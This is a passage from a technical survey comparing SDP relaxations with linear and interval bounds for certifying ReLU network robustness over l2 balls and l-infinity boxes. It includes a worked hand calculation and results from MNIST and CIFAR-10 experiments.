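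Soletskyi and Dalrymple suspect that the SDP bound on the box becomes too imprecise to guide training, citing this theorem and their measured gaps. The theorem alone is weak support, because it is consistent with an absolute gap that grows like √d while the ratio stays constant, and also with a gap that doesn't grow.

The radius matters less than the dimension here. If the network has no biases and the region is centred at zero, doubling ε doubles the true worst case, the SDP bound and the linear bound. The gap between each bound and the true worst case is therefore proportional to ε, and their ratio stays constant. Biases break this proportionality. In a small enough region, few neurons switch on or off, and Soletskyi and Dalrymple expect linear bounds to be accurate enough there.

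*Optimal estimates for the ℓᵖ-Lipschitz constants of deep random ReLU neural networks* (Dirksen, Finke and colleagues, 2025) determines the Lipschitz constant of deeper networks up to a constant factor. Without biases, the true worst case is at most the Lipschitz constant times ε. The result requires hidden layers much wider than the input and assumes normally distributed weights. After rescaling to the weights used above, the Lipschitz constant does not grow with d for ℓ2 perturbations and grows like √d for ℓ∞ perturbations, at every fixed depth. The true worst case and the limit on the SDP bound therefore still scale the same way with d.

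The gap between the Lipschitz constant and the limit in the SDP theorem widens with depth. Each extra hidden layer divides the Lipschitz constant by about √6, apart from a slow logarithmic factor, because the weights cut the squared length of a typical vector to a third and ReLU halves what is left. The same layer multiplies the limit by 1.15, so the ratio of the limit to the Lipschitz constant grows by a factor of about 2.8 per layer in both norms.

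### Linear bounds over the ball

The proof for linear bounds starts from the range of each coordinate, −ε to ε. The input y of a hidden neuron then ranges over ±ε times the sum of the absolute values of its weights, or about ±ε√d/2. The upper line for this range is

z ≤ y/2 + ε√d/4.

At x = 0 every y is 0, but the linear relaxation allows z = ε√d/4 for the neurons with positive output weights and z = 0 for the others. The positive output weights sum to about √h/4, so the bound is at least ε√(dh)/16. For h = 3d this is 0.11εd.

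This argument is sound for the box. Soletskyi and Dalrymple also state the result for the ball, but there the first step replaces the ball with the box around it. Over the ball itself, y ranges only over ±ε‖w‖, where w is the neuron's row of weights and ‖w‖ is about 1/√3. A verifier can easily use this smaller range, because the maximum of a linear function over a ball has a simple formula. The same argument then gives ε√h/(8√3), which is ε√d/8 for h = 3d. The sloping parts of the lines add only a term of order ε, so linear bounds with the correct ranges grow like ε√d on the ball, rather than εd.

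The table collects the orders for one hidden layer without biases, with estimates for ε = 1, d = 100 and h = 300.

| | Ball: order | Ball: d = 100 | Box: order | Box: d = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True worst case | ε | 0.17 to 0.33 | ε√d | 1.3 to 2.7 |
| SDP bound | ε | at most 0.91 | ε√d | at most 9.1 |
| Linear bound, ranges taken over the region itself | ε√d | at least 1.25 | εd | at least 10.8 |
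| Linear bound, ranges taken over the surrounding box | εd | at least 10.8 | εd | at least 10.8 |

For both norms, with the correct ranges, linear bounds exceed the true worst case by a factor of order √d, while the SDP bound has the same order as the true worst case. The correction weakens the stated result for the ball, but the SDP bound is still tighter than the linear bounds.

Linear bounds can be exact on a box. For example, with ε = 1, the sum of ReLU(xᵢ) over 100 coordinates has a true worst case of 100 on the box, because all coordinates can equal 1 together, and the linear bound is also 100. On the ball, the true worst case is only 10, reached when every coordinate is 0.1. The linear bound there is 55, because the upper lines z ≤ (xᵢ + 1)/2 must hold for each coordinate all the way up to 1. The SDP bound is exact on both regions. Chiu and colleagues prove that their closely related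 SDP relaxation is exact for every weighted sum of this kind over a ball centred at zero. Each neuron here depends on a single coordinate, so any SDP gap on the box must come from neurons that mix several coordinates.

### Where the factor √d comes from

The separation between the two methods goes back to Raghunathan and colleagues, whose 2018 proof Soletskyi and Dalrymple adapted. They considered a box of half-width 1 and one hidden layer of h neurons, with every weight chosen at random from −1 and 1 and every output weight equal to 1. The linear bound is then at least hd/2, while with high probability the SDP bound is at most

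γ(h√d + d√h)

for a constant γ, which is close to 1 in large networks. With h = d = 100, the linear bound is at least 5,000 and the SDP bound at most about 2,000. With h = d = 10,000, the figures are 50 million and 2 million.

For a single neuron, the linear bound is at least as tight as the SDP bound. If y ranges from −1 to 3, then at y = 0 the linear relaxation allows values of z up to 0.75 and the SDP relaxation up to 0.87. The SDP's advantage comes from shared inputs, as in the earlier two-neuron example. For the arrow entering one neuron to reach its greatest length, d, all the input arrows must lie along one line, with signs that match that neuron's weights. Another neuron's weights have different signs, so the same input arrows mostly cancel there and leave a length of about √d. The linear relaxation does not account for this conflict.

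Because no output weight in this network is negative, both terms now add to the value of the attack x = sign(g) from above, which reaches at least about 0.4(h√d + d√h) on the box. The SDP bound is therefore at most about 2.5 times the true worst case, however large d and h become.

### When the relaxation is exact on a ball

Rates of growth cannot show whether the gap is zero. Zhang studied exactness through a related problem: find the smallest ℓ2 change to an input x̂ that brings the hidden values within a distance ρ of a chosen target ẑ. The relaxation gives a lower limit on the size of this change, and it is exact if the limit equals the true minimum. (Zhang also requires the solution to be unique, so that a solver can find it.)

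For a single neuron, Zhang's condition is complete. The relaxation is exact if and only if

ρ ≥ |ẑ| or ρ < ẑ/(1 − min{0, x̂/ẑ}).

With the target ẑ = 1, the relaxation is exact for every ρ if x̂ is positive, but if x̂ = −1 it is inexact for every ρ from ½ up to 1. At ρ = 0.8, for instance, the input must rise from −1 to 0.2, a change of 1.2, but the relaxation gives a lower bound of only 1.04. The range of radii where the relaxation is inexact starts at 1/(1 + |x̂|), so it widens as x̂ becomes more negative.

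Zhang explains the band geometrically. For a fixed input vector x, the ReLU conditions confine the hidden vector z to a spherical cap, part of the ball whose diameter runs from the origin to x. The relaxation finds the input vector nearest to x̂ whose cap comes within ρ of the target. The boundary of the set of such vectors is a dome-shaped hyperboloid. Its top lies on the line along e, and x̂ lies below it on the same line. If x̂ is close to the top, the top is the nearest point of the dome and corresponds to a real input. If x̂ is further down, the nearest point is on the walls, off the line along e, so it doesn't correspond to a real input.

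Zhang proves exactness for one hidden layer too, provided that ρ is small compared with every entry of the target and x̂ is not too far away. This covers less than it may seem to:

- The condition uses the inverse of WWᵀ, which exists only if the layer has no more neurons than inputs. The networks above, with h = 3d, do not qualify.
- With such a small ρ, every neuron must be on near the target. The network is linear there, and the true problem is already easy.
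- Misclassification corresponds to the limit in which ρ goes to infinity and the target recedes. For a correctly classified input, the condition cannot hold in that limit.

Azuma, Kim and Yamashita (2025) make a stronger claim in *Tight Semidefinite Relaxations for Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks*. They state that for one hidden layer the relaxation always has an exact solution when the input region is an ℓ2 ball. For a box, they establish exactness only for diagonal weight matrices, where each neuron depends on one coordinate. *Order-2 Tightness of Block-Sparse SOS Relaxations for One-Layer ReLU Network Verification* (2026) lists both cases as established.

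A small example contradicts the claim for the ball. Take three unit vectors u₁, u₂ and u₃ in the plane, 120 degrees apart, and the function

f(x) = |u₁ᵀx| + |u₂ᵀx| + |u₃ᵀx|.

Six ReLU neurons compute it, because |y| = ReLU(y) + ReLU(−y). The true worst case over the disc of radius 1 is 2, at x = u₁. The relaxation also allows P[x] = 0 with two perpendicular input arrows of squared length ½. The arrow entering each neuron then has length 0.71 and is perpendicular to e, so each hidden value can reach half that length, 0.354, and the six values add up to 2.12. Adding layer bounds of 0 and 1 for each neuron does not exclude this solution. The proof wrongly assumes that the coefficients expressing the input arrows in terms of the hidden arrows stay fixed when the hidden arrows change.

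Exactness on the ball therefore does not carry over from quadratic functions to ReLU networks, even with one hidden layer.

### Several layers

Adding a second hidden layer can make an exact relaxation loose even when it does not change the function. Zhang shows this with ReLU(ReLU(x)), which equals ReLU(x) for every x. With one hidden layer, the hidden vector must lie in a ball around the target. With two, only the last hidden vector must lie in that ball, and the first must satisfy the weaker hyperboloid condition.

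For example, when x̂ = −1 and ẑ = 1, the one-layer relaxation is exact for every ρ below ½, and at ρ = 0.4 it gives the true minimum of 1.6. With two layers, it gives 1.43 at the same radius and is not exact for any ρ between 0 and 1. The gap between the bound and the true minimum is only about ρ² for small ρ, so an inexact relaxation can still be useful.

Zhang also tested exactness on networks that classify handwritten digits, solving 1,000 instances for each setting. For a convolutional network, the relaxation was exact in up to 100% of instances when it included only the first layer, and in none when it included two or more layers. In these tests, Zhang recorded only whether the relaxation was exact, not how large the gap was.

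A reviewer of Zhang's paper objected that the analysis leaves out layer bounds, which greatly affect tightness in practice. Raghunathan and colleagues also found that, without these constraints at the intermediate layers, their SDP failed to certify more than 90% of test images. Soletskyi and Dalrymple's theorem omits them too, but its upper limits still hold because adding valid constraints can only lower a certified bound. Zhang's findings that the relaxation is loose for several layers are less secure, since layer bounds may remove some of the fake solutions that cause the looseness.

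## A calculation by hand: one network, one relaxation, two norms

The SDP relaxation for one small network can be solved exactly by hand, over both regions and in every dimension. The calculation does not come from the literature, but each step is short enough to check.

### A perfect classifier for the box dataset

The network has one hidden layer with two neurons per coordinate:

f(x) = Σᵢ [ReLU(xᵢ − 1) + ReLU(−xᵢ − 1)].

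The first neuron for coordinate i is active when xᵢ is above 1, and the second when xᵢ is below −1. The output is the sum of the distances by which the coordinates fall outside the interval from −1 to 1.

With 2d neurons, f classifies the box dataset perfectly. Every coordinate of an inner point lies between −1 and 1, so f = 0. Every outer point has at least one coordinate equal to 1.3 or −1.3, so f is at least 0.3. Any threshold between 0 and 0.3 therefore separates the two classes.

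Since f is 0 throughout the unit box and the unit ball, the true worst case is 0 in both norms for every radius ε ≤ 1. The gap between the certified bound and the true worst case therefore equals the certified bound.

The SDP here contains only the ReLU conditions and the constraint on the input region, with no layer bounds. The SDP that Soletskyi and Dalrymple describe in their training method has the same constraints.

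### Solving the relaxation

Each entry of P is an inner product of two vectors. The vector xᵢ represents input i, and aᵢ and bᵢ represent its two neurons. The SDP maximises the sum of the neurons' projections onto the unit vector e, which is Σᵢ (aᵢ + bᵢ)·e.

For a neuron with input vector y and output vector z, the ReLU equation is ‖z‖² = z·y. This places z on the sphere whose diameter runs from 0 to y. The centre of the sphere is y/2 and its radius is ‖y‖/2, so the largest possible projection of z onto e is

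(y·e + ‖y‖)/2.

This would be 0 if y pointed along −e, as it does for a real input that leaves the neuron off, but it is positive for any other direction of y.

The vector aᵢ has y = xᵢ − e, and bᵢ has y = −xᵢ − e. Write s for ‖xᵢ‖² and t for xᵢ·e. The two input vectors then have squared lengths s + 1 − 2t and s + 1 + 2t. Adding the two largest projections gives

½√(s + 1 − 2t) + ½√(s + 1 + 2t) − 1.

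The average of two square roots is at most the square root of the average, so coordinate i contributes at most

√(1 + s) − 1.

It reaches this value at t = 0, when xᵢ is perpendicular to e. The remaining ReLU conditions, z ≥ 0 and z ≥ y, also hold there, since each neuron has input −1 and value (√(1 + s) − 1)/2. Only the region links one coordinate to another.

On the box, every s can be as large as ε². On the ball, the values of s must add up to at most ε², and because the square root flattens as s grows, the best choice is to divide ε² equally among the coordinates. The certified bounds are therefore

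- box: d(√(1 + ε²) − 1);
- ball: d(√(1 + ε²/d) − 1), which is always below ε²/2.

For d = 1 and ε = 1, we can write the solution in the plane. With e = (1, 0) and x = (0, 1), we get a = (0.207, 0.5) and b = (0.207, −0.5), and their projections onto e add up to 0.414. The entry of P that represents the product of the two neurons is −0.207, although the product of two ReLU outputs cannot be negative.

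*A Sequential Framework Towards an Exact SDP Verification of Neural Networks* (2020) gives a general explanation for such fake solutions. No constraint limits the angle between an input vector and e, so there is always a spherical cap of permitted outputs, and the cap's height limits the gap for that neuron. Here every input value is 0, so the height depends only on the length of the input vector. On the box, each input vector can have length ε at a right angle to e in any dimension, but on the ball, if all the input vectors are equally long, each can have length at most ε/√d.

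A single neuron can produce a gap. For ReLU(x − 1) with x between −1 and 1, the best input vector has length 1 and makes an angle of 60 degrees with e, which gives a certified bound of 0.25. The second neuron's bound is largest when the vector tilts in the opposite direction, so the pair reaches 0.414 rather than 0.5. Azuma and colleagues prove that the relaxation for one neuron is exact if the neuron is on at the centre of the interval, but this neuron is off there. This neuron is also a simpler counterexample to their claim about the ball than the network with six neurons, because in one dimension the ball is an interval.

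### How the gap grows

The table gives the certified bound, and so the absolute gap, for three dimensions and three radii.

| d | Box, ε = 0.1 | Box, ε = 0.5 | Box, ε = 1 | Ball, ε = 0.1 | Ball, ε = 0.5 | Ball, ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.005 | 0.118 | 0.414 | 0.005 | 0.118 | 0.414 |
| 10 | 0.050 | 1.18 | 4.14 | 0.005 | 0.124 | 0.488 |
| 40 | 0.200 | 4.72 | 16.6 | 0.005 | 0.125 | 0.497 |

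In one dimension, the box and the ball are the same interval, so the gaps are equal. As d increases, the gap on the box grows in proportion to d, while the gap on the ball barely changes. For small radii, both gaps grow like ε², whereas in the networks without biases they were proportional to ε.

At ε = 1, the certificate also fails for the ball, because the ball's bound is at least 0.414, which is above every threshold that separates the box dataset. With a threshold just under 0.3, the SDP certifies the ball up to a radius of about 0.77 in any dimension, but it certifies the box only up to about 0.25 at d = 10 and 0.12 at d = 40.

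Raising the threshold does not help on the box. The certificate would pass at ε = 1 only if the threshold were at least 0.414d. But the maximum of f over the outer class is 0.3d, reached at the corners, where every coordinate is 1.3 or −1.3, so a threshold that high would misclassify the entire outer class.

To separate the effect of the region's shape from that of its size, we can compare the unit box with the ball of radius √d, which passes through the box's corners. Substituting √d for ε in the ball's formula gives d(√2 − 1), exactly the bound for the box. As with the quadratic functions, the d separate constraints give no tighter a bound than the single constraint of the surrounding ball. However, the true worst case over this larger ball is not 0. If d is a multiple of 4, it is d/4, reached by setting a quarter of the coordinates to 2 and the rest to 0.

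| d = 40 | True worst case | Certified bound | Absolute gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball of radius 1 | 0 | 0.497 | 0.497 |
| Box of half-width 1 | 0 | 16.6 | 16.6 |
| Ball of radius √40 | 10 | 16.6 | 6.6 |

About 60% of the gap on the box therefore arises because the SDP gives the same bound for the box as for the ball around it. The other 40% would remain if the region were that ball. The gap on the unit ball stays small partly because the ball is round and partly because it is small.

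### Interval bounds give the exact answer

Interval bounds, the method in the field that needs the least computation, are exact for this network. In both the unit box and the unit ball, every coordinate lies between −1 and 1. Every neuron's input then lies between −2 and 0, so its output is 0. Interval bounds therefore give a maximum of exactly 0 in both norms and every dimension, and so do linear bounds.

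The same information tightens the SDP. With layer bounds l = u = 0, the extra constraint for a hidden neuron is P[z²] ≤ 0, so the neuron's vector has length zero. This rules out the fake solution, and the certified bound becomes 0.

Only some SDPs include this constraint. The 2018 program of Raghunathan and colleagues limits only the values that enter each layer. With one hidden layer, these are the network's inputs, so the program would leave the gap in the table unchanged. A current verifier, such as the one in *Fast SDP certification of neural networks* (Boyer, Rambour and colleagues, 2026), would close the gap because it requires z ≤ 0 for every neuron whose upper limit is at most 0.

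Methods can also be combined, because one valid proof is enough to certify an input. In *Cascading Robustness Verification*, Maleki, Adibi and colleagues (2026) first run verifiers that need little compute, then use an SDP only on the inputs those verifiers fail to certify. In one test on handwritten digits with ℓ∞ perturbations, a linear method followed by an SDP certified 36% of the inputs, against 22% for the SDP alone. The difference arose partly because the SDP solver failed to converge on some inputs.

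Interval bounds work well here only when every neuron is off throughout the region. At ε = 1.1 and d = 40, each of the 80 neurons can reach 0.1, so the interval bound is 8 in both norms. The true worst case is 4 on the box, because the two neurons of a coordinate cannot both be on, and 0.1 on the ball, because two coordinates cannot both exceed 1. The SDP without layer bounds is looser than the interval bound on the box, at 19.5, but much tighter on the ball, at 0.6.

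### What every certified network must give up

So far, the calculation shows that this SDP cannot certify one perfect classifier. Another network might separate the classes and still pass, because the certified bound depends on the weights as well as on the function they compute.

For the SDP without layer bounds, a separate argument rules this out on the box whenever d is at least 2. The 2d points with one coordinate equal to 1.3 or −1.3 and all others equal to 0 belong to the outer class. Running each point through the network produces a matrix P of products. The average of these 2d matrices satisfies the ReLU conditions, because those conditions are linear in P and hold for every real input, inside the region or not. The average of xᵢ² is 1.69/d, which is below 1, so the averaged matrix is a permitted solution for the unit box, although none of the points lies in that box.

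The SDP's value for this matrix is the network's average output over the 2d outer points. If the network classifies all of them correctly, that average is above the threshold, and so is the certified bound. The argument applies to ReLU networks with any number of layers and neurons.

The same construction fails on the ball. Every point on the outer sphere has squared length 1.69, so any average of these squared lengths is also 1.69, but the constraint allows at most 1.

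Duality, which turned the question for quadratic functions into a search for λ, gives a more general version. If the SDP certifies f ≤ T on the unit box, then there are numbers λᵢ ≥ 0 with

f(x) ≤ T + Σᵢ λᵢ(xᵢ² − 1) for every x.

The network must then assign every point with Σᵢ λᵢxᵢ² ≤ Σᵢ λᵢ to the inner class. When all the λᵢ are positive, these points form an ellipsoid that passes through every corner of the box and extends beyond its faces. When the λᵢ are also equal, the ellipsoid is the ball of radius √d. For the unit ball, the corresponding condition is f(x) ≤ T + λ(‖x‖² − 1), and the region is the unit ball itself. This condition therefore does not reduce accuracy on the sphere dataset, though it does not guarantee that a perfect certified network exists there.

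In two dimensions, we can calculate how much accuracy the box loses. Suppose one outer point (1.3, u) is on the right side of the square and another, (v, 1.3), is on the top. If u and v are both within 0.557 of zero, the averages of x₁² and x₂² over the two points are at most 1, so a certified network must misclassify at least one of them. The same holds if we replace the right side with the left, or the top with the bottom. The network therefore misclassifies the whole middle part of both vertical sides or of both horizontal sides. If the data are spread evenly along the sides, this is 21% of the outer class, which limits accuracy to about 89%. Soletskyi and Dalrymple report 98.6% for their two-dimensional box network, which suggests that it satisfied the SDP constraint only approximately.

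Layer bounds remove this obstacle as well. They need to hold only for inputs inside the box, so inputs outside it may violate them. When the outer points do, the SDP no longer permits averages over them as solutions. In the network f, each of the 2d outer points gives one neuron the value 0.3, above that neuron's upper bound of 0. With layer bounds, the SDP certifies this perfect classifier on the unit box in every dimension.

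## Measured gaps between certificate and attack

In the hand calculation we knew the true worst case exactly, but for most networks experimenters can only compare a certified bound with the strongest attack they have found. Soletskyi and Dalrymple made this comparison in both norms while varying the dimension. Most other measurements come from image benchmarks, where the dimension is fixed and the radius varies.

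### The 2024 gap experiment

In September 2024, Soletskyi and Dalrymple measured gaps over the ball and the box of radius 1 around zero. Their networks had d inputs and 3d neurons in each hidden layer. For each setting, they initialized ten networks with random weights. They left some networks untrained and trained others on the sphere or box dataset until accuracy reached 95% or stopped improving. They then computed certified bounds with the SDP and with α-CROWN, and subtracted an attack bound from each.

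Under ℓ2 perturbations, the gap between the SDP certificate and the attack hardly grew with the dimension d. Under ℓ∞ perturbations, it grew, but more slowly than d. Training made the gap much wider under both norms. The α-CROWN bound was about ten times worse than the SDP bound in almost all cases.

These measured gaps also include any amount by which the attack falls short of the true worst case. On small networks, Soletskyi and Dalrymple found that the attack came very close to the exact maximum, but on larger ones they had no exact value to compare it with.

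The attack may also weaken as d grows. It draws 256 random points in the region and follows the gradient of the highest output among them. That gradient moves only the point with the highest output, so the attack is in effect a single climb from the best of 256 starting points. In a high-dimensional region, this climb could easily end at a local maximum well below the true one, and the measured gap would then grow even if the SDP's gap did not. This weakens the finding for the box more than for the ball. The measured gap is an upper limit on the SDP's gap, so where it hardly grows, the SDP's gap must stay small too.

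Absolute gaps are also hard to compare across the two norms. Over the ℓ∞ box, the true worst case of a random network grows with d, as the measured gap does, so the ratio between the certified bound and the true worst case could still be constant.

For trained networks, the gap also depends on the scale of the output. If we multiply the output weights and the final constant by ten, a classifier with threshold 0 makes the same decisions, but its gap is ten times as large. Training usually increases the weights, because the loss rewards outputs far from the threshold, so part of the widening after training may reflect larger outputs rather than a looser relaxation. In an extreme case, Soletskyi and Dalrymple found that when ordinary training did produce a perfect and safe classifier, its weights were too large for either the SDP or α-CROWN to verify it. Reporting ratios instead of gaps would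 not solve the problem, because the true worst case of a good classifier can be zero or negative.

### Handwritten digits under ℓ∞ perturbations

Certified accuracy avoids the problem of scale because it depends only on whether the bound falls below 0. Most of the measurements use MNIST, a standard set of 28 × 28 pixel images of handwritten digits, so d = 784. Pixel values run from 0 to 1.

In 2018, Raghunathan and colleagues tested their SDP, with layer bounds, on three networks and 1,000 random MNIST images, allowing each pixel to change by up to 0.1. None of the networks had been trained with this SDP.

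| Network | Robust accuracy under PGD | Certified by SDP | Certified by linear bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hidden layer, trained with an earlier SDP bound | 85% | 80% | 3% |
| One hidden layer, trained with linear bounds | 82% | 80% | 78% |
| Three hidden layers, trained on PGD attacks | 91% | 82% | 0% |

The SDP came within 2 to 9 percentage points of the attack on all three networks. On the first network, it certified more images than the bound used in training, which certified 65%. The linear bounds worked only on the network trained for them. Raghunathan and colleagues attribute this to the number of neurons that can switch between on and off. A linear bound is exact for a neuron that cannot switch. For a typical image, 20% of the neurons in the second network could switch, compared with 75% in the first.

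They also measured how far each image was from misclassification after the attack, using the right class's lead over the closest wrong one. The average lead was 4.5 for images that the SDP certified and 1.2 for the others. Many of the uncertified images had a very small lead, so a stronger attack might have succeeded on some of them. Certified accuracy is a limited measure of tightness because it can miss a large gap when the network's leads are large. An image with a lead of 4.5 is certified even if the bound is too high by 4.

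In *Certified Robustness via Sparse Second-Order Cone Relaxations* (October 2026), Maleki, Sadig and colleagues tested a network of the same design as the first one in the table, with a hidden layer of 500 neurons, again at ε = 0.1. They compared the SDP with linear bounds and with a new relaxation that takes more computation than the linear bounds but less than the SDP.

| Method | Accuracy | Minutes per image |
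|---|---|---|
| PGD attack (upper limit) | 90.00% | – |
| SDP | 86.15% | 329 |
| Second-order cone relaxation | 52.31% | 0.31 |
| Linear bounds | 12.31% | – |

The cone relaxation starts from the linear bounds and adds a small part of the matrix P. For this network, P has 1,285 rows and more than 800,000 distinct entries. In its standard setting, the cone relaxation keeps the squares and at most 32 products per hidden layer, which it selects by their estimated influence on the output. For each selected pair of variables a and b, it requires

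P[ab]² ≤ P[a²] P[b²].

Every positive semidefinite matrix satisfies this inequality for every pair, but so do some matrices that are not positive semidefinite. The cone relaxation certifies four times as many images as the linear bounds, but fails to certify 34% of the images that the SDP certifies. Much of the SDP's tightness on the box therefore comes from constraining all the products together.

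The SDP's certified accuracy is 3.85 percentage points below the accuracy under attack. The percentages are consistent with a sample of 130 images, in which case the difference is only five images.

The results are sensitive to the radius. At ε = 0.12, the cone relaxation certified 13.85% of images on this network, and the linear bounds certified none. The comparison at this radius includes neither the attack nor the SDP, so it does not show how much of the drop in certified images is a real loss of robustness.

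In a second test, Maleki and colleagues also ran the attack. They used 300 images and a convolutional network trained for certified robustness at ε = 0.1. At that radius, the cone relaxation certified 94.33% of the images, and robust accuracy under PGD was 94.67%, a difference of one image. At ε = 0.15, the relaxation certified 8% and accuracy under PGD was 32%, a difference of 72 images. Training had kept the bounds tight at 0.1 but not at 0.15. The test did not include the full SDP, so the low certified accuracy at 0.15 may be specific to the cone relaxation, which needs less computation.

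### The same networks under both norms

In *Tight Certification of Adversarially Trained Neural Networks via Nonconvex Low-Rank Semidefinite Relaxations*, Chiu and Zhang (2023) tested the same three MNIST networks, each with two hidden layers of 100 neurons, under both ℓ2 and ℓ∞ perturbations. Comparing results from different networks cannot separate the effect of the norm from the effect of training.

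Chiu and Zhang make the SDP tractable by writing P as UUᵀ, where U has at most ten columns, which reduces the number of unknowns from about a million to about ten thousand. The problem is then no longer convex, so a solver might stop at a point that is not optimal. To still obtain a valid certificate, they insert the solver's multipliers, which play the same role as λ in the S-lemma, into the dual problem. Any non-negative multipliers for the inequality constraints give a valid bound after a correction for the smallest eigenvalue of the dual matrix, so a poor solution can make the bound looser but not invalid.

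An ℓ2 radius of 1 and an ℓ∞ radius of 0.1 can't be compared directly, so the table compares the two norms at radii where the attack leaves a similar number of images unbroken. The counts are from Chiu and Zhang, out of 1,000 images. "Undecided" images are those that the attack fails to break and the SDP with layer bounds fails to certify.

| Training | Region | Unbroken by PGD | Certified, with layer bounds | Undecided | Certified, without layer bounds |
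|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| On PGD attacks | ℓ2, 1.3 | 614 | 569 | 45 | 559 |
| On PGD attacks | ℓ∞, 0.15 | 626 | 484 | 142 | 366 |
| With linear bounds | ℓ2, 1.0 | 755 | 730 | 25 | 708 |
| With linear bounds | ℓ∞, 0.15 | 727 | 672 | 55 | 597 |
| Ordinary | ℓ2, 0.5 | 732 | 696 | 36 | 534 |
| Ordinary | ℓ∞, 0.03 | 775 | 729 | 46 | 617 |

With layer bounds, the SDP leaves more images undecided on the box than on the ball in all three pairs. It leaves three times as many for the network trained on attacks, but only slightly more for the one with ordinary training. Without layer bounds, the order reverses for the ordinary network, with 198 undecided images on the ball and 158 on the box. At a similar level of attack success, the box is usually harder for the SDP, but the size of the difference depends on the network and on the layer bounds.

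Chiu and Zhang also ran α,β-CROWN, which extends α-CROWN with a search that repeatedly splits the problem into a case where a neuron is on and a case where it is off. It certified 535 images in the second row, so at least 51 of the 142 undecided images there are robust, and the SDP failed to certify them. But on the ball in the first row, α,β-CROWN certified only 399 images, far fewer than the SDP.

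The vector picture of the relaxation suggests why the box is harder. At these radii, the ball limits the total squared length of the input vectors, measured from the image, to 1.3² = 1.69. On the box, a mid-brightness pixel can move by 0.15 in both directions, but a black pixel can only become brighter, which halves the width of its range. The limits on squared length for the 784 pixels add up to between 4.4 and 17.6, depending on the image. The box therefore leaves much more squared length for fake solutions than the ball does, even though a similar number of attacks succeed.

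The number of undecided images also rises with the radius. For the network trained on attacks, it rises from 12 to 45 to 60 on the ℓ2 ball as ε increases from 1.0 to 1.3 to 1.5, and from 40 to 99 to 142 on the ℓ∞ box as ε increases from 0.10 to 0.13 to 0.15. Chiu and Zhang point out that any polynomial-time method must loosen somewhat, because the exact problem is NP-hard. In their view, a verifier needs to be tight only up to the radius at which the attack starts to succeed, because robustness cannot be certified beyond it.

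Depth loosens the SDP more when it lacks layer bounds. Chiu and Zhang compared networks with four, six and nine hidden layers. On the ball, the SDP without layer bounds became loose at six layers, and at nine it was looser than the best linear bounds. With layer bounds, it stayed much tighter than the linear bounds at all three depths and in both norms. These results agree with Zhang's analysis of several layers and partly answer the reviewer's objection that layer bounds matter in practice.

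The ordinary network in the table also casts some doubt on another result from Maleki and colleagues, who report that the cone relaxation certified 60% of images at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.10 on a network with two hidden layers and standard training. On Chiu and Zhang's ordinary network, only 401 of 1,000 images withstood PGD at half that radius. The two networks may differ in size and training, but 60% is surprisingly high for a network trained without adversarial examples.

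### Why linear bounds do badly on the ball

α-CROWN loses tightness under ℓ2 perturbations because it builds its linear bounds over the box around the ℓ2 ball. SDP-CROWN, which Chiu and colleagues published in June 2025, removes this looseness.

The sum of ReLU(xᵢ) over 100 coordinates, an earlier example, shows how the correction works. Since ReLU(y) = y/2 + |y|/2, the sum equals

½Σᵢ xᵢ + ½Σᵢ |xᵢ|.

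A linear upper bound with slopes of ½ needs a constant at least as large as ½Σᵢ |xᵢ| anywhere in the region. On the box of half-width 1, every |xᵢ| can be 1, so the constant is 50. On the ball of radius 1, the |xᵢ| add up to at most √100 = 10, so a constant of 5 is enough. α-CROWN uses 50 in both cases. Since ½Σᵢ xᵢ is at most 5 on the ball, its bound there is 55. SDP-CROWN keeps the slopes but uses a constant of 5, which gives a bound of 10, the true worst case.

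More generally, for a ball centred at zero and a layer of n neurons, each applied to a single coordinate, let gᵢ be the slopes of the upper lines, scaled by the output weights. The constant falls from

ε(|g₁| + … + |gₙ|) to ε√(g₁² + … + gₙ²).

The improvement is a factor of √n if all the slopes are equal, and zero if a single neuron dominates. When the centre is not zero, Chiu and colleagues obtain the constant from the dual of a small SDP. This SDP replaces the full matrix of products with one 3 × 3 matrix per neuron, and a single constraint for the ball links these matrices. Its dual adds one adjustable number λ per layer. Every positive λ gives a valid bound, so the verifier can tune λ together with the slopes of its lines.

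No such gain is available on the box. Chiu and colleagues cite a 2019 result by Salman and co-workers showing that the usual linear bounds on the box are already essentially the best possible for methods that treat each neuron separately.

Chiu and colleagues tested SDP-CROWN on nine networks, using 200 images for each. The table below shows five of those networks. CIFAR-10 contains small colour photographs, each with 3,072 input values. The last column uses a simple bound that multiplies the norms of the weight matrices, much as in the proof of the SDP scaling theorem.

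| Network | ℓ2 radius | Robust accuracy under PGD | SDP-CROWN | α-CROWN | Product of norms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 1.0 | 54% | 32.5% | 1.5% | 29% |
| MNIST, small convolutional | 0.3 | 84.5% | 81.5% | 0% | 77.5% |
| MNIST, large convolutional | 0.3 | 84% | 79.5% | 0% | 77% |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-A | 24/255 | 55.5% | 49% | 7.5% | 39% |
| CIFAR-10, large convolutional | 8/255 | 72.5% | 63.5% | 2.5% | 47.5% |

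The large CIFAR-10 network has about 65,000 neurons, far too many for a full SDP. SDP-CROWN took 73 seconds per image on it. Adding a search over neurons to α-CROWN helped little on this network, and the best result among three such methods was 6%.

The comparison with α-CROWN makes SDP-CROWN's improvement look larger than it is on these networks. Chiu and colleagues had retrained all of them to have a small product of norms, to make certification possible. This product alone already certifies many images in well under two seconds of total computation. SDP-CROWN gains between 2.5 and 16.5 percentage points over it across the nine networks.

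SDP-CROWN also loses much of the tightness of the full SDP. Only one of the nine networks, the fully connected MNIST network, was small enough for the full SDP. On it, the full SDP, solved with Chiu and Zhang's method, certified 53% of images, within one point of the upper bound from the attack. SDP-CROWN certified 32.5%, and the best search method certified 41%. The full SDP took 0.3 hours per image, and SDP-CROWN took 2.5 seconds.

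Soletskyi and Dalrymple expected that replacing α-CROWN with another linear method would not change the findings of their 2024 gap experiment. That is plausible for the ℓ∞ box, but less so for the ℓ2 ball. Part of the tenfold difference between α-CROWN and the SDP on the ball probably came from enclosing the ball in a box, and a linear method can avoid this, as SDP-CROWN does.

### Small regions and large ones

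On small boxes around single images, the SDP with layer bounds can certify almost every image that the attack fails to break. For Chiu and Zhang's ordinary network at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.02, the attack failed on 910 images and the SDP certified 898 of them, missing about 1%. At 0.05, the attack failed on 401 images and the SDP certified 267, missing a third. For the network trained on attacks, the share that the SDP missed rose from 5% at 0.10 to 23% at 0.15.

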